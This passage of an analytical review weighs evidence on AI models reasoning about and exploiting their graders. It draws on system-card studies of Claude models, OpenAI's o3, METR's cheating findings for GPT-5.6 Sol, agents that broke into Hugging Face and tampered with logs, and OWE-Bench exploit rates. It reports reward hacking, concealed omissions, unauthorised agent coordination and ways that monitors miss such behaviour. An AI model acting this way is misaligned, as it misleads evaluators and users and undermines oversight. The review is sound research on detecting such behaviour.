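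In ordinary use, metagaming seems to be rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The samples came from different models, so the two rates aren't comparable. Both rates also depend on the search recognising the model's vocabulary. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading it, and the researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review.

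### Grader awareness that the model does not write down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar written reasoning from early in training. An early snapshot of the model, asked to schedule a promotional post, listed things that "the grader" probably checked, although the task hadn't mentioned a grader. In another case, the user had asked for something to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Anthropic considers these cases concerning because they imply that the model was putting the appearance of success ahead of success. It found no clear cases of this in the final model.

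In a biological-risk test, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests had to meet two competing requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would certainly mark a failure there but probably couldn't verify the other. If this written reasoning guided the choice, the model acted on a prediction about what its evaluator could check. Anthropic found this case while searching 780 transcripts for deliberate underperformance. Researchers read the five transcripts that an automatic grader had flagged, so the other 775 may contain more reasoning of this kind.

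Anthropic then looked for reasoning about graders that the model had not written down. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates the activations at one point in a text into a short description in words. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each. In about 5 per cent of episodes, a Claude model judged that the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model being trained had mentioned grading. A second classifier judged that the model being trained was trying to game the grader in 0.5 per cent of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading.

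A sample of 50 tokens could make the rate too low or too high. If one token in a hundred carried signs of grader awareness, the sample would miss them completely about 60 per cent of the time. But suppose that the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and that one flag was enough to mark an episode. False alarms would then mark

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent of episodes, even if the model never thought about graders. Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates. It has some confidence from other early experiments that the NLA isn't simply making the signs up, and thinks the true rate could be higher.

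Even if the 5 per cent is accurate, most of it need not involve any information about a grader's weaknesses.

### Suppressing the representation of a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports a fuller study. Højmark and colleagues describe the study as steering Fable 5, but Anthropic ran it on another version of the model and warns that results from the final version could differ significantly.

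Anthropic sorted its coding environments into those with a higher and a lower risk of "grader hacking" (exploiting a model that does the grading). Signs of grader awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader appeared almost only there. But Anthropic assigned the risk labels itself, and the difference doesn't show that the model had identified which graders were exploitable, since the high-risk tasks may just look more like graded exercises.

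To check the NLA, the researchers compared the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" with its activations on versions that added that someone would grade the code. They used the differences as directions for grader awareness. Activations from the high-risk environments lay further along these directions than those from the low-risk ones, and among the high-risk transcripts, those the NLA had flagged lay further along than the rest. Random false alarms would not produce this agreement, so the finding is firmer than the 5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Grader awareness also increased during training. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

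The researchers then steered the model against three of these directions while it worked on high-risk coding tasks. They kept the steering weak enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. It reduced three habits:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

The reward for behaviour in these environments also fell, and it fell most for the direction most specifically about exploiting a judge's style preferences.

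This experiment applies the removal test from the theory section to a frontier model, and it suggests that the model was using a representation of being graded to earn reward. However, Anthropic says that steering mainly affected how the model presented its work, and had less effect on what its programs did or how it designed them. Anthropic didn't measure these other effects, so it isn't known whether the model made more or fewer errors, or whether its graders would have caught more of them. Beigi and colleagues' removal experiment on a much smaller coding model did reduce hacking itself.

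The three habits could mislead a grader if they made poor work look careful. But a model's claim that it followed the instructions may be true, and Anthropic doesn't report how often such claims were false.

Grader awareness isn't the only thing that produces the habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly. Something else in the prompts must also have triggered the habits. We would expect this from selection, because it can attach a habit to any feature of a prompt that was associated with reward.

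### When awareness makes a model more honest

Anthropic also steered an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 against its representations of being tested in 200 simulated scenarios, which made unprompted deception and important omissions more common. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer. Part of the change may be general damage, because the steering noticeably degraded the model's output and steering against unrelated directions generally had smaller effects of the same kind. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being evaluated may make the model modestly more honest.

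If so, tests may overstate how honest a model is with users it doesn't suspect of testing it. This makes Anthropic's more reassuring results harder to interpret. In one test, Opus 4.8 had to summarise coding work that had partly failed, and left out the failures 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported on unwritten grader awareness in Mythos Preview too. The comparison suggests that a model can reason about graders in training and still mislead people less than its predecessor, but Opus 4.8 might also have behaved better because it recognised the test.

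Both system cards also describe models that seemed to have information they didn't pass on. When a user asked about an image that wasn't there, Opus 4.8 invented a description, even though an activation pattern associated with missing attachments was present. Anthropic calls this dishonesty knowing but not necessarily strategic. A strategic liar would be unlikely to choose this lie, because a user who knows what the image shows will probably notice at once. A model can apparently have information that its answer is false without using any information about who can check it.

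### Agents that tried to find out how a scorer worked

Outside testers have seen frontier models exploit their evaluators much more openly. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its usual software for running agents.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how METR uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long people need. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, and on that basis it estimated about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting those runs as successes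 raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR considers reliable.

An evaluator that accepted every loophole would have overestimated the model more than twentyfold. But it isn't clear from the figures how the model found the loopholes. It could have reasoned about the scoring or reproduced tricks that had earned reward in training.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research investigated together, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with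 logs. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated without permission. In the investigators' reconstruction, reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

If this is right, the agents didn't know in advance what their evaluator would accept, and they worked hard to find out. Selection can't have already reinforced this particular scheme, though training could have strengthened a general habit of looking for the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw a milder version of that habit during o3's training, when the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Capable agents may therefore not need to start a task with the knowledge that helps them mislead, because they can acquire it as they work.

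### Few exploit attempts on an engineering benchmark

Other evidence suggests that such behaviour is uncommon when a benchmark protects its scorer. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 frontier models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 trials in total. Language models read every trial for signs that an agent was pursuing the score without doing the work, and people checked each reported case. This review found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3 per cent). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, and only eight exploit attempts earned any reward.

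The benchmark was designed so that cheating would rarely succeed. Cole and colleagues scored the finished work on a separate system, using their own copies of the checking code. Before accepting a task, they also told agents to maximise the score without doing the work, sometimes giving them the checking code. We would expect few attempts from models with no inclination to cheat, but also from models that saw little chance of success. METR's tasks evidently gave GPT-5.6 Sol more opportunities to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't among the 14 models in the benchmark. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general rate of cheating.

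The rate also varied between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon made an attempt in 11 of its 208 trials (5.3 per cent), accounting for more than a quarter of the 38 trials with an attempt.

Another result from the benchmark is more relevant to whether models can mislead evaluators without knowing what those evaluators cannot check. The agents could see some test cases, and Cole and colleagues scored the finished work on those cases and on hidden ones. The work scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. About one software attempt in seven passed every check on the visible cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Someone who had only the visible cases would have accepted these programs.

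The models don't seem to have known how badly their work would do on hidden cases. Asked to forecast their hidden scores from a record of each run, all 14 overestimated them, by 21 points on average. They expected a gap of only 5.5 points between visible and hidden cases. In about half of the runs, the model mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off. A model trying to deceive might also inflate its forecast, but an honest mistake is the better explanation, because an agent that expected to fail on hidden cases would have had good reason to fix its work.

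Cole and colleagues suggest that some agents may fit visible tests so closely because their training rewarded passing them, but say they haven't tested this for any model. If this explanation is right, weak tests may mislead evaluators far more often through ordinary overfitting than through deliberate exploits. About 14 per cent of software attempts passed the visible checks and failed completely on the hidden ones, while only 1.3 per cent of all trials contained an exploit attempt. These figures cover different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

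### Whether written reasoning drives the action

Much of this evidence consists of what models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that o3's reasons for misaligned actions can't be read directly from its chain of thought. Hu and colleagues' models wrote ordinary plans and then wrote programs that ignored them.

An earlier paper by Schoen and others found that o3's remarks about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved, though that result concerns awareness of a test, not beliefs about what a grader can verify. The belief-change experiment on o3 and the steering of the Mythos 5 version both changed behaviour without relying on what the models wrote.

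Steering has its own problems. Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered o3 both ways along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed, and in some tests steering either way removed the misaligned actions. They take this as a sign that the distinction between evaluation and deployment wasn't the concept o3 was using.

The opposite worry is that written reasoning understates what a model takes into account. Højmark and colleagues found signs of this in o3, and add that a model might learn to obscure its reasoning if that reasoning is monitored. Both concerns appear to arise in a transcript from Mythos 5's training. A coding agent found the reference solution in its project's history and used it, which the task did not forbid. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded but justified the choice as ordinary engineering. It did not tell the user about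 the reference solution. The NLA described the same moment as reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice.

The NLA's description makes the justification look like a pretence, but the description isn't a direct record of the model's thoughts, and Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is acting on that concept.

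### Selected transcripts and self-assessment

Researchers usually publish transcripts because they are striking, so a few transcripts are weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs. Researchers can address this by reporting rates over a defined sample, as Anthropic did for its training episodes and Cole and colleagues did for every trial. These rates still depend on a classifier and a threshold, but other researchers can dispute them in ways they can't dispute an anecdote. The single transcript in which Opus 4.8 weighed what its grader could verify shows that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is.

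The Hugging Face incident shows that even a large collection of transcripts can be hard to interpret. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. The Decoder, summarising what OpenAI first reported, wrote that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, whereas the investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The motive matters here because an agent that steals the answers can pass without knowing anything about how the scorer works.

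Another problem is that developers supply most of this evidence about their own models. The study of o3's training did involve an outsider, since Schoen, who worked on it with OpenAI's Nitishinskaya, is at Apollo Research, whose alignment tests the study used. Anthropic's studies used Claude models as classifiers, which may share blind spots with the models they were judging. The developers did publish unfavourable findings, including the rise in metagaming after safety training and the signs of unwritten grader awareness. But Anthropic chose which environments and behaviours to measure in its own models, and its judgement that grader awareness has had no serious effect on alignment rests partly on its own tests, which the model may recognise.

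Other outside investigators have had limited access. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. For the Hugging Face incident, three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints their opening statement, which says that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR has since called on companies to log such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. Anyone can recheck the 38 exploit attempts that Cole and colleagues studied, because they released their agents' transcripts, but readers can't do this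 for the findings on o3's training run or on the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic steered.
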